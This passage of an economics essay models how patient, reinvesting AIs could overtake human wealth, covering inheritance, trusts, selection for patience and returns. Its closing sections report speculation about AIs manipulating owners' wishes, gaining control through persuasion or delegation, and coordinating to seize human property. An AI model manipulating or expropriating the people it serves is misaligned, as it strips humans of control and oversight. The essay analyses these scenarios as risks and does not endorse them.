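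Leaving 78% of one's wealth is different from reinvesting 78% of one's income. Someone who spends all their income but never touches their capital leaves 100% of their wealth and reinvests nothing. Between 1995 and 1998, the people in the survey spent on average about $4,100 a year more than their income, or a little over 2% of their wealth. Although they were leaving most of their wealth, they were slowly falling behind anyone who reinvested any income.

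Evidence about who receives the money counts against Barro's model. Parents who wanted to maximise their family's welfare would leave more to their poorer children, but studies that Kopczuk and Lupton review found that parents generally do not. *What do bequests in married couples with a surviving spouse tell us* (2025) examined the actual bequests that American couples made to each child after one spouse had died. It found no support for altruistic or dynastic models. The bequests were consistent with parents rewarding children for help or favouring their biological children. Horioka (2025), however, surveys research on many countries and concludes that people sometimes leave money out of altruism and sometimes out of selfishness.

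Some families surely plan for centuries, but most apparently do not. The saving that bequests produce today therefore depends heavily on people dying before they spend their money.

### Division among heirs

A fortune that survives its owner usually has to be shared. Suppose it is worth W and grows at g a year, that generations are T years apart, and that everyone in the family has n children who inherit equally. After k generations, each heir has

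W × (e^(gT)/n)^k.

Each heir is as rich as the founder if the fortune grows at g = ln(n)/T, where n is the number of children each person has and T is the years between generations. With 30 years between generations, the fortune must grow by 2.3% a year if each person has two children, and by 3.7% if each has three. The table shows a fortune that starts at $1 billion over three generations, or 90 years.

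| Growth of the fortune | Family's total | Each heir, two children per parent | Each heir, three children per parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1 billion | $125 million | $37 million |
| 2% | $6 billion | $756 million | $224 million |
| 5% | $90 billion | $11.3 billion | $3.3 billion |

Marriage can offset the division of a fortune among heirs. Suppose the heirs marry people as rich as themselves and each couple has two children. Each child then receives half of two fortunes, which is as much as one parent had. The table applies to a family whose members marry people with little money.

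Dividing a fortune among heirs does not in itself change humanity's total wealth. In the middle row, 27 heirs have $224 million each, which adds up to the same $6 billion that one heir would have owned. A family can therefore drop out of the ranks of the rich within a century without changing the share of wealth that humans own.

But smaller fortunes may grow more slowly. In Carroll's example, one person with $109 million would keep $99 million, while ten heirs with a tenth each would together keep only $79 million, because each has their own household to pay for. Heirs with smaller fortunes may also lack access to private investments that only large investors can buy.

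How a fortune is divided among heirs would matter more to individuals if wages disappeared. Parents today also give their children knowledge, culture and genes that help them earn a living. Trammell and Patel expect these to stop mattering under full automation, so a child's eventual wealth would depend on the parents' wealth per child and the fraction they passed on. Having more children would then leave each one poorer. If governments permanently capped inequality, Trammell and Patel think the groups with the highest birth rates could come to dominate.

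An AI-run firm does not have to divide its property when it copies its AI. If the copies share a goal, they can all work for one fund. Twenty-seven cousins could also keep their money together in a family company, but they would have to agree on how much to pay out.

### Dissipation and commitment

Dissipation covers everything that breaks up or uses up a fortune, including division, heirs' spending, fees, taxes and bad management. These losses look the same to the family but affect humanity differently. If an heir loses an estate at cards, someone else gains it, but if the heir spends it on parties, the food and labour are used up. Fees and taxes fall in between, because their effect on humanity depends on how much of the money the lawyers and governments consume.

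Trammell and Patel think that family fortunes have been smaller and shorter-lived because they are "periodically splurged". Suppose that in each generation, one rich family in four spends everything. A given family then has about a 6% chance of keeping its fortune for ten generations. Across many such families, with 30 years between generations, the losses slow the growth of their combined wealth by only about one percentage point a year. That is equivalent to consuming 19% of income when capital returns 5%, but just 3% when it returns 30%. In a very fast-growing economy, reckless heirs could therefore ruin most dynasties while barely reducing humanity's share of wealth, and steady spending by careful heirs could reduce it more.

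A family that loses its fortune today can still earn a living and perhaps another fortune. Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation it could essentially never recover, so rich parents would pay more for ways to restrict what their heirs do with the money, which they call commitment technology. Complex family trusts already let people leave wealth to descendants who have no right to spend it quickly. AI agents may be much easier to commit to a policy than human trustees are.

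For example, a founder could instruct an AI trustee to reinvest 95% of a fund's income and pay the heirs the rest. If the fund held $10 million and returned 30%, the heirs would share $150,000 in the first year, and their payments would grow by 28.5% a year. At such returns, a family could live well and still save nearly as much as a patient AI. The trustee might also avoid the fees and delays that consumed Thellusson's trust, if it stayed loyal to the family and nobody could persuade it to relax its instructions.

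Governments and courts could still undo the arrangement. In 1752 a Scottish court cancelled a landowner's plan to use his rents to buy more land for 60 years, because it left his living heirs with only a "small pitiful" allowance. A strict trust also makes a fortune less flexible. Thellusson ordered his trustees to buy land just as Britain was industrialising, and they could not use the income for anything else. The Scottish Law Commission thinks the best modern reason to limit trusts is that they give the dead power over later generations. It suggested letting courts alter an old trust when circumstances had changed materially. Such a rule would keep some flexibility, but impatient heirs could also use it to challenge the trust.

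Trammell and Patel add that people might one day stop dying. There would then be no heirs to squander their fortunes, and no inheritance tax. Accidental bequests would disappear too, although someone who expected to live for centuries would have a strong reason to save for themselves.

Longer lives could also lead parents to give earlier. If the young could no longer save from wages, and parents kept their fortunes until they died, people might spend most of their lives far poorer than in their last few decades. Trammell and Patel expect that parents might respond by passing on more wealth well before they die, which would give younger relatives more years to spend it.

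### Children as imperfect copies

Christiano saw the same drift in families as in organisations, because parents cannot choose their children's values. Even a parent who cares about freedom of choice has reason to want children who care about it too.

The same problem applies to patience. Suppose that people on average reinvest 50% of their income, that a founder reinvests 90%, and that each child inherits half of a parent's difference from the average. The founder's child reinvests 70%, the grandchild 60% and the great-grandchild 55%. If each controls the fortune for 30 years, the family's reinvestment rate averages about 69% over the 120 years. A trust that held all four generations to 90% would leave the family about 3.6 times as rich as it would be without the trust at a 5% return, and about 2,000 times as rich at 30%.

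Christiano argued that if people could pass on their values reliably, those who cared most about the distant future would eventually have the most influence, because they would save more and some would have more children. In Ramsey's model, the patient household ends up with all the wealth for much the same reason, but it never dies, so it stays patient. Real families lose some of their patience at each inheritance, which may help explain why no thrifty family owns all the world's wealth.

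The loss matters less to humanity than to the founder because, as with a university endowment, a change of purpose alone does not reduce what humans own. The human share falls when heirs are less patient than their parents. If patience fades as it does in the founder's family, the descendants of unusually patient people are nearly always less patient than their parents. But the children of spendthrifts also move back towards the average, and some of them will save more than their parents did.

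## How far these goals narrow the gap with a patient AI

Someone who buys company shares and someone who pays for malaria nets may both have a goal that could absorb any amount of money. A year later, only the investor has something left to sell. We can use the four questions for estimating retained value to compare all six kinds of case.

| Money goes to | What the spender still controls | Other possible uses | Earnings, compared with the best alternative | Main threats |
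|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company shares | The shares and their votes | Almost any, after a sale | About the same | Ordinary business losses |
| A city on Mars | The city, while it still needs supplies | Few, unless someone buys it | Nothing for decades | The long wait, and settlers who refuse to pay |
| Claims on stars and galaxies | The claim, if others respect it | Many, until the owner burns the fuel | Much higher for nearby stars, much lower for other galaxies | Rivals who arrive first or ignore the claim |
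| A foundation's grants | Nothing | None | Nothing | None, because the money has already gone |
| A university's teaching and research | Its standing | Few | Some gifts and fees | Rivals that spend more |
| Descendants | Nothing after death, except through a trust | Whatever heirs or trustees choose | About the same, less fees | Heirs who spend, taxes and lawsuits |

Only the shares do well on all four questions. Claims on nearby stars might do even better, but nobody can enforce one yet. Bequests do badly for the parent, who has died by then, but for humans as a group, an inheritance that the heirs keep invested is as good as shares.

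### Spending 8% of income on expansive goals

Suppose humans reinvest 90% of their income in the ordinary way, spend 8% on expansive goals and consume the other 2%. Suppose also that AIs reinvest everything, capital returns 30% a year, and humans start with 99 times as much wealth as AIs. Few people save like this today, but at such returns it would not require much sacrifice. A $10 million fortune would earn $3 million a year, and its owner could consume $60,000 of that.

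The humans' effective reinvestment rate is 90% plus 8% times the retained value of their expansive spending. The wealth-ratio formula then gives the date of parity, when AIs own as much as humans. The table uses retained values for humans as a group, on the assumption that whatever they retain earns 30%.

| What the 8% buys | Retained value | Human share after 100 years | Years until parity |
|---|---|---|---|
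| Banquets, or a Martian city that takes 40 years to pay | 0 | 83% | 153 |
| University spending, or a Martian city that robots build in five years | 0.2 | 89% | 182 |
| Cash gifts to poor households | 0.4 | 93% | 225 |
| Anything that keeps half its value | 0.5 | 94% | 255 |
| Starship | 0.7 | 96% | 348 |
| Company shares, or bequests that heirs keep invested | 1 | 98% | 766 |

Not counting the expansive spending, humans reinvest ten percentage points less than AIs. The spending closes eight of those points if it keeps all its value, and four if it keeps half. To hold the ratio at 99 to 1, it would have to produce $1.25 of value for every dollar spent. A probe to a nearby star might conceivably do that, but a patient AI could buy the same probe.

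The date of parity is most sensitive to the retained value when that value is high. Raising the retained value from 0 to 0.3 delays parity by 48 years, while raising it from 0.7 to 1 delays parity by more than 400. But growth at 30% would use up the solar system's energy in about a century, so the shares after 100 years are a better guide. Expansive goals change those shares by at most 15 percentage points, and most of the ways people actually pursue these goals change them by less.

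### Assets that keep their value but grow slowly

Retained value can be misleading when an owner keeps an asset that earns little. Suppose the 8% buys land around a holy site. The owners could always sell the land to believers for what they paid, but it earns only 5% a year, and they use that income to buy more of it.

Let W be the humans' ordinary wealth and E the value of the land. Ordinary wealth grows by 0.9 × 30%, or 27% a year. The owners spend 8% of their 30% return on land, which is 0.024W a year, so the value of the land changes each year by

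0.05E + 0.024W.

Over time the land grows as fast as the ordinary wealth that pays for it, and the ratio of E to W settles at

0.024/(0.27 − 0.05) = 0.109.

Human wealth therefore ends up about 11% higher than if people had spent the 8% on banquets, but it still grows at 27% a year. Buying the land delays parity by less than four years, from 153 years to nearly 157, even though the land always sells for its full cost and so has a retained value of 1 on paper.

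The owners would do better to take out the 5% each year and put it into ordinary investments. Human wealth would then grow at about 27.4% and reach parity after about 182 years. Owning an asset they could sell preserves their freedom to choose, but it helps them compete with the AI only if they move the money, or at least the income, into something that grows faster.

### Endless erosion or a one-time advantage

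In these calculations the human share keeps falling until growth ends. Christiano expected a milder result. He thought that if AIs spent everything on influencing the future and humans spent only a tenth of their resources on it, an AI that began with 1% of the resources might end up with about 10% of the influence. He suggested counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. On that approach, humans lose some influence once because they care less about the long term, but they keep pace afterwards.

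Suppose that a fifth of human wealth serves long-term goals and its owners reinvest all the income, while people consume the other four fifths. Out of every 100 units of wealth, AIs start with 1 and humans with 99, of which 19.8 serve long-term goals. Those 19.8 units grow at the same rate as the AIs' wealth. Once people have consumed everything else, humans own 19.8 units for every 1 that AIs own, so the human share has fallen from 99% to about 95%, where it stays.

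The forecasts differ because they are based on different assumptions about which wealth funds consumption. In the formula, people spend part of every human fortune each year, and they spend more as the fortune grows. Christiano's approach separates human wealth into a part that people consume and a part that they never spend.

One person's finances show when such a separation is possible. Someone with $10 million who earns 30% a year and wants to spend $1 million a year forever could set aside $1 million/0.30, or $3.3 million, to pay for it. The other $6.7 million could grow as fast as any AI's fortune, so they would fall behind by a third at the start and no further after that. If they want their spending to grow by 15% a year, they have to set aside $1 million/(0.30 − 0.15), or $6.7 million. If they want it to grow by 20%, they need the whole $10 million, which leaves nothing to keep up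 with the AI.

Satiable wants therefore produce something like Christiano's one-time advantage, because spending on them levels off. Expansive goals are more dangerous because spending on them can rise as fast as the fortune does. If that spending buys nothing that keeps its value, the erosion continues indefinitely.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, called this answer "too glib" in the discussion under Christiano's post. People might decide after enough thought that they should have given the long term far more weight. Even a single loss of influence could then deprive them of much of what the universe might have offered, and Dai was not sure that it would happen only once. The problem is worse when less human wealth serves long-term goals. If a tenth does instead of a fifth, the human share settles at 91%, which most people could probably accept. If only a hundredth does, the share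 settles at about 50%.

Dai also argued that an AI assistant that follows its owner's short-term wishes will follow even the mistaken ones, which an unaligned AI could exploit. For example, an assistant that arranged banquets at its owner's request would help the owner fall behind.

Christiano replied that he did worry about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future, particularly that they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He thought this would do more harm than dropping out of the competition. In the example where a fifth of human wealth serves long-term goals, if people gave a quarter of the remaining wealth to such an AI instead of consuming it, AIs would have 20.8 units and humans 19.8. The human share would then settle at 49% instead of 95%.

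People may also care how they acquire resources, and Christiano accepted that an AI without such scruples could pull ahead. He doubted this would matter much, but small differences in returns have large effects. If scruples reduced the human return from 30% to 29%, parity in the banquet case would come after 118 years instead of 153.

He thought a majority might win back the advantage by taxing savers. In the banquet case, a 10% tax on AIs' income would slow their growth to 27% a year, the same as the humans'. A tax on all savers would work less well, because it would also slow the humans who reinvest everything, who do the most to keep the human share from falling.

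### Selection for patience

An average reinvestment rate doesn't show how much individuals differ. Suppose that a fifth of human wealth belongs to people who reinvest all their income and the rest to people who reinvest 90%, for an average of 92%. AIs would reach parity after about 191 years if every human reinvested 92%, but they never reach it if the wealth is divided between these two groups.

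| Year | Humans who reinvest everything | Humans who reinvest 90% | AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| 50 | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| 100 | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| 200 | 94% | 1% | 5% |

The human share never falls below 95%, but people who reinvest 90% of their income go from owning most of the world to owning almost none of it. They are still richer than before in absolute terms, but they fall behind other humans, who gain most of the share they lose. AIs gain only four percentage points.

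Even the most patient people have to consume something. If the humans in the top group spent 2% of their income on themselves, AIs would catch up with them too, after about 498 years. For these humans to hold their share indefinitely, their consumption would have to level off.

Christiano argued in 2013 that selection favours patience but not one patient person's values over another's, because anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to gather resources first. In Forethought's account of how "long views win", trade could also give patient people control of future resources much faster than saving would. Someone who cares only about the next 50 years could sell their claim on everything after that to someone who cares only about that later period, though the buyer might be an AI.

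Patience alone would not make a human save like a patient AI. The share that a family reinvests, in the formula used earlier for inherited fortunes, is

(r − δ)/(ηr),

where r is the return, δ is the family's impatience and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its usefulness. The table compares a typical family with one that has no impatience and one whose wants satiate more slowly.

| Family | Reinvests at a 5% return | Reinvests at a 30% return |
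|---|---|---|
| Typical: δ = 2%, η = 1.5 | 40% | 62% |
| No impatience: δ = 0, η = 1.5 | 67% | 67% |
| Slower satiation: δ = 2%, η = 1 | 60% | 93% |

At a 5% return, removing impatience raises saving more than slowing satiation does. At 30%, removing impatience barely raises saving, while slowing satiation brings the family close to the AI's rate. A fast-growing economy would therefore select mainly for people who always find a use for more resources.

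This supports Trammell's claim in the conversation with Patel that people who never stop wanting more capital would eventually own most of the wealth. He distinguished this from a taste for human company. One person may insist on a human therapist while another is happy with an AI, but if extra capital loses its appeal equally quickly for both, they should save about the same amount and differ mostly in what they buy. Wanting to explore the universe, by contrast, changes how much someone saves.

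Saving a lot is not enough if the saver takes too much risk. Trammell and Patel expect long-run wealth to go to people who roughly follow the Kelly rule, which means investing to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. For example, an investment might be equally likely to gain 80% or lose half its value each year. Its average return is 15%, but one good year and one bad year turn $100 into $90. Someone who put half their money into it each year and kept the rest in cash would have $105. Founders with a grand goal may find this rule hard to follow, because it can forbid staking everything on the project they care about.

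In *On Evolved Values* on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson predicts that evolution will produce descendants, biological or artificial, who know that they simply value having more descendants. People content to pursue their present values with the resources they have would become a shrinking fraction of the population. Hanson gives the example of someone who builds a useful bridge at the expense of their own long-term reproduction, which leaves fewer people in later generations inclined to build bridges.

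Christiano's patient people accumulate resources as a means to something else, while Hanson's descendants want growth itself. The two would behave alike as long as growth remained the best way to get what the patient people wanted, and would diverge once the patient people began using their wealth for its purpose. Selection would have little chance to act against the patient people if they could wait until there was nothing left to claim, but Hanson's descendants would gain on them if they used some of their wealth sooner. Hanson thinks only a strong government over the whole of civilisation could stop this process, and he fears that such a government would let civilisation slowly rot.

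### Doubts about who inherits the future

Christiano hoped that the people who shaped the long-term future would have values not much worse than his own. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests this hope with the replicator equation, which biologists use to model competing strategies. If x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which the group grows and f̄ is the average rate for everyone, the share changes at the rate

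x(f − f̄).

The same equation describes shares of wealth if f is the return multiplied by the share of income that each group reinvests.

Crawford models a population in which 1% care about the long term and share Christiano's values, 0.2% are fanatics and 98.8% care mainly about the near future. Their growth rates are 1.5, 1.8 and 1, respectively. The share of people with Christiano's values rises to just over 20%, then falls as the fanatics overtake them. Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead forever, but he finds it just as implausible that people with Christiano's values would always grow faster than every fanatical group.

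Crawford also doubts that caring about the future brings influence over it. People who take the long term seriously know how uncertain they are about the effects of their actions and about their own values, so they may hesitate to act drastically. People who care only about the present can still have lasting effects. His example is Donald Trump's withdrawal of the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

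This is a good reason not to assume that patient people will create a good future, but a weaker reason to think they will lose the race for wealth. Buying shares and reinvesting the dividends is not drastic, and people who are unsure of their values have a particular reason to do it, since they can use the money for whatever they later decide matters. Hesitating would put them at a greater disadvantage if they had to claim a star before a rival did. If fanatics did win, their wealth would still count towards the human share, whether or not anyone else would want them in charge.

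### AIs with costly goals

In *Post AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that if AIs own capital and have goals of their own, economists should probably count what the AIs spend on those goals as consumption. A reader of the essay replied that an AI that buys things to become more productive is investing. If AIs did consume on a vast scale, say by collecting paperclips for fun, the reader would doubt that anyone had solved the alignment problem.

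An AI can have an expensive goal and still postpone it. If it values paperclips equally no matter when they exist, it can make far more of them by first investing its money at a 30% return. It would start early only if it had some reason to hurry, such as a risk of losing its wealth.

In the simple model of giving described earlier, a foundation's best payout rate equals its yearly risk of losing the fund. If the same rule applied to an AI facing a 1% risk, it would spend 1% of its wealth each year, or about 3% of its income at a 30% return. The gap with humans who reinvest 90% of their income would then shrink from ten percentage points to seven, and parity would take about 230 years instead of 153.

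Competition among AIs would undo some of this narrowing. Patel argued that even without a catastrophe, selection would favour AI-run firms that grow. Suppose that half of AI wealth belongs to AIs that spend a fifth of their income and the other half to AIs that spend nothing. The spenders soon hold only a small share of AI wealth, and the rest reach parity with humans after about 176 years, only 23 years later than if every AI had saved everything. A few very patient AIs would be enough to keep the human share falling, so it could stop falling only if nearly all AIs were costly to satisfy.

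### Lower returns when everyone accumulates

Imas raised a different objection in the same conversation. If people have all the capital they want, he argued, returns on investment will fall, so the rich will consume more. He pointed out that the world has become enormously richer since 1820 and many more people invest, yet consumption has kept pace and kept people employed.

Patel replied that full automation would remove the old reason for returns to fall, since robots could build more robots without workers. But returns could still fall for other reasons, such as a shortage of energy or land.

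If they fell for everyone, AIs would gain on humans more slowly. They would not stop gaining. Subtracting the typical family's growth rate, (r − δ)/η, from the AI's growth rate, r, shows how fast the family falls behind:

r(1 − 1/η) + δ/η.

With δ at 2% and η at 1.5, the family would fall behind the AI by about 11% a year when the return is 30%, and by 3% when it is 5%. Even at a zero return, the family would fall behind by 1.3% a year, because it would spend its capital while the AI kept its own. If the family started with 99% of their combined wealth, the AI would catch up after about 41 years at a 30% return, 153 at 5% and 345 at zero. Imas may well be right that returns will fall, but that would only delay the AI catching up with impatient humans.

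Trammell added that the return on investment depends on what the investor wants to buy. Suppose that one robot can build enough others to make 100 by next year, while the price of a robot falls by 99%. Someone who wants robots for a settlement will have 100 times as many by waiting, but someone who wants to see a ballet gains nothing, because next year's 100 robots will buy the same number of tickets as this year's one.

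The ballet lover therefore has little reason to save, while the settler and the AI have a very strong one. This makes expansive goals more valuable to the human side than the earlier calculations imply, because they could lead some people to invest when those with ordinary tastes see no point in it.

### Ownership without control

All these calculations count wealth that humans legally own. Kulveit writes that economists usually take property rights for granted, but like Lermen, he thinks these rights are only as strong as the state that enforces them. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* similarly describes it as odd to imagine AI with such fantastic abilities still under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025.

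Humans could also lose control without losing any legal rights. Kulveit compares people living with far more capable AIs to a five-year-old living with adults. Parents can force or trick a child into wanting something else, but often they only need to explain the consequences or show the child something new. If AIs could change adults' wishes as easily, a person might own a fortune and give every instruction on how to use it, yet still be carrying out an AI's plans. Laws already protect children from some kinds of influence, and Kulveit thinks adults might need similar protection.

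Income is even weaker evidence of control than ownership. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks several ways of sharing the wealth that AI produces by how much control they give citizens. A basic income gives people money but lets them influence the underlying capital only by voting for politicians. If the state owns shares in a fund, it can also vote as a shareholder, and if citizens own shares themselves, they can vote directly. Citizens would have the most control if each owned some valuable equipment and a switch to shut it down, which would replace workers' current power to strike.

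Trammell and Ho note that developed countries already make large payments to people whose labour they don't value highly, especially the elderly, so people might keep an income even if they had little control. That is reassuring for anyone who mainly wants to live well, but it would not help someone who wants to settle a galaxy, because they need to direct the robots and not just receive a payment.

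A slow loss of control would matter more than any of the differences in saving considered so far. If 1% of the wealth humans control passed to AIs each year, through persuasion, bad contracts or careless delegation, AIs in the banquet case would reach parity after 39 years instead of 153. Even if humans reinvested all their income, AIs would reach parity after 68 years. The early losses matter most because humans start with 99 times as much wealth as AIs, so losing 1% of human wealth in the first year roughly doubles what AIs have.

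Zvi thinks protecting human wealth too well could also be dangerous. If humans were not losing their share fast enough, he would expect AIs to eventually coordinate to seize human property while respecting one another's. He notes that groups with a large part of a society's wealth but little other power have often had their property seized.
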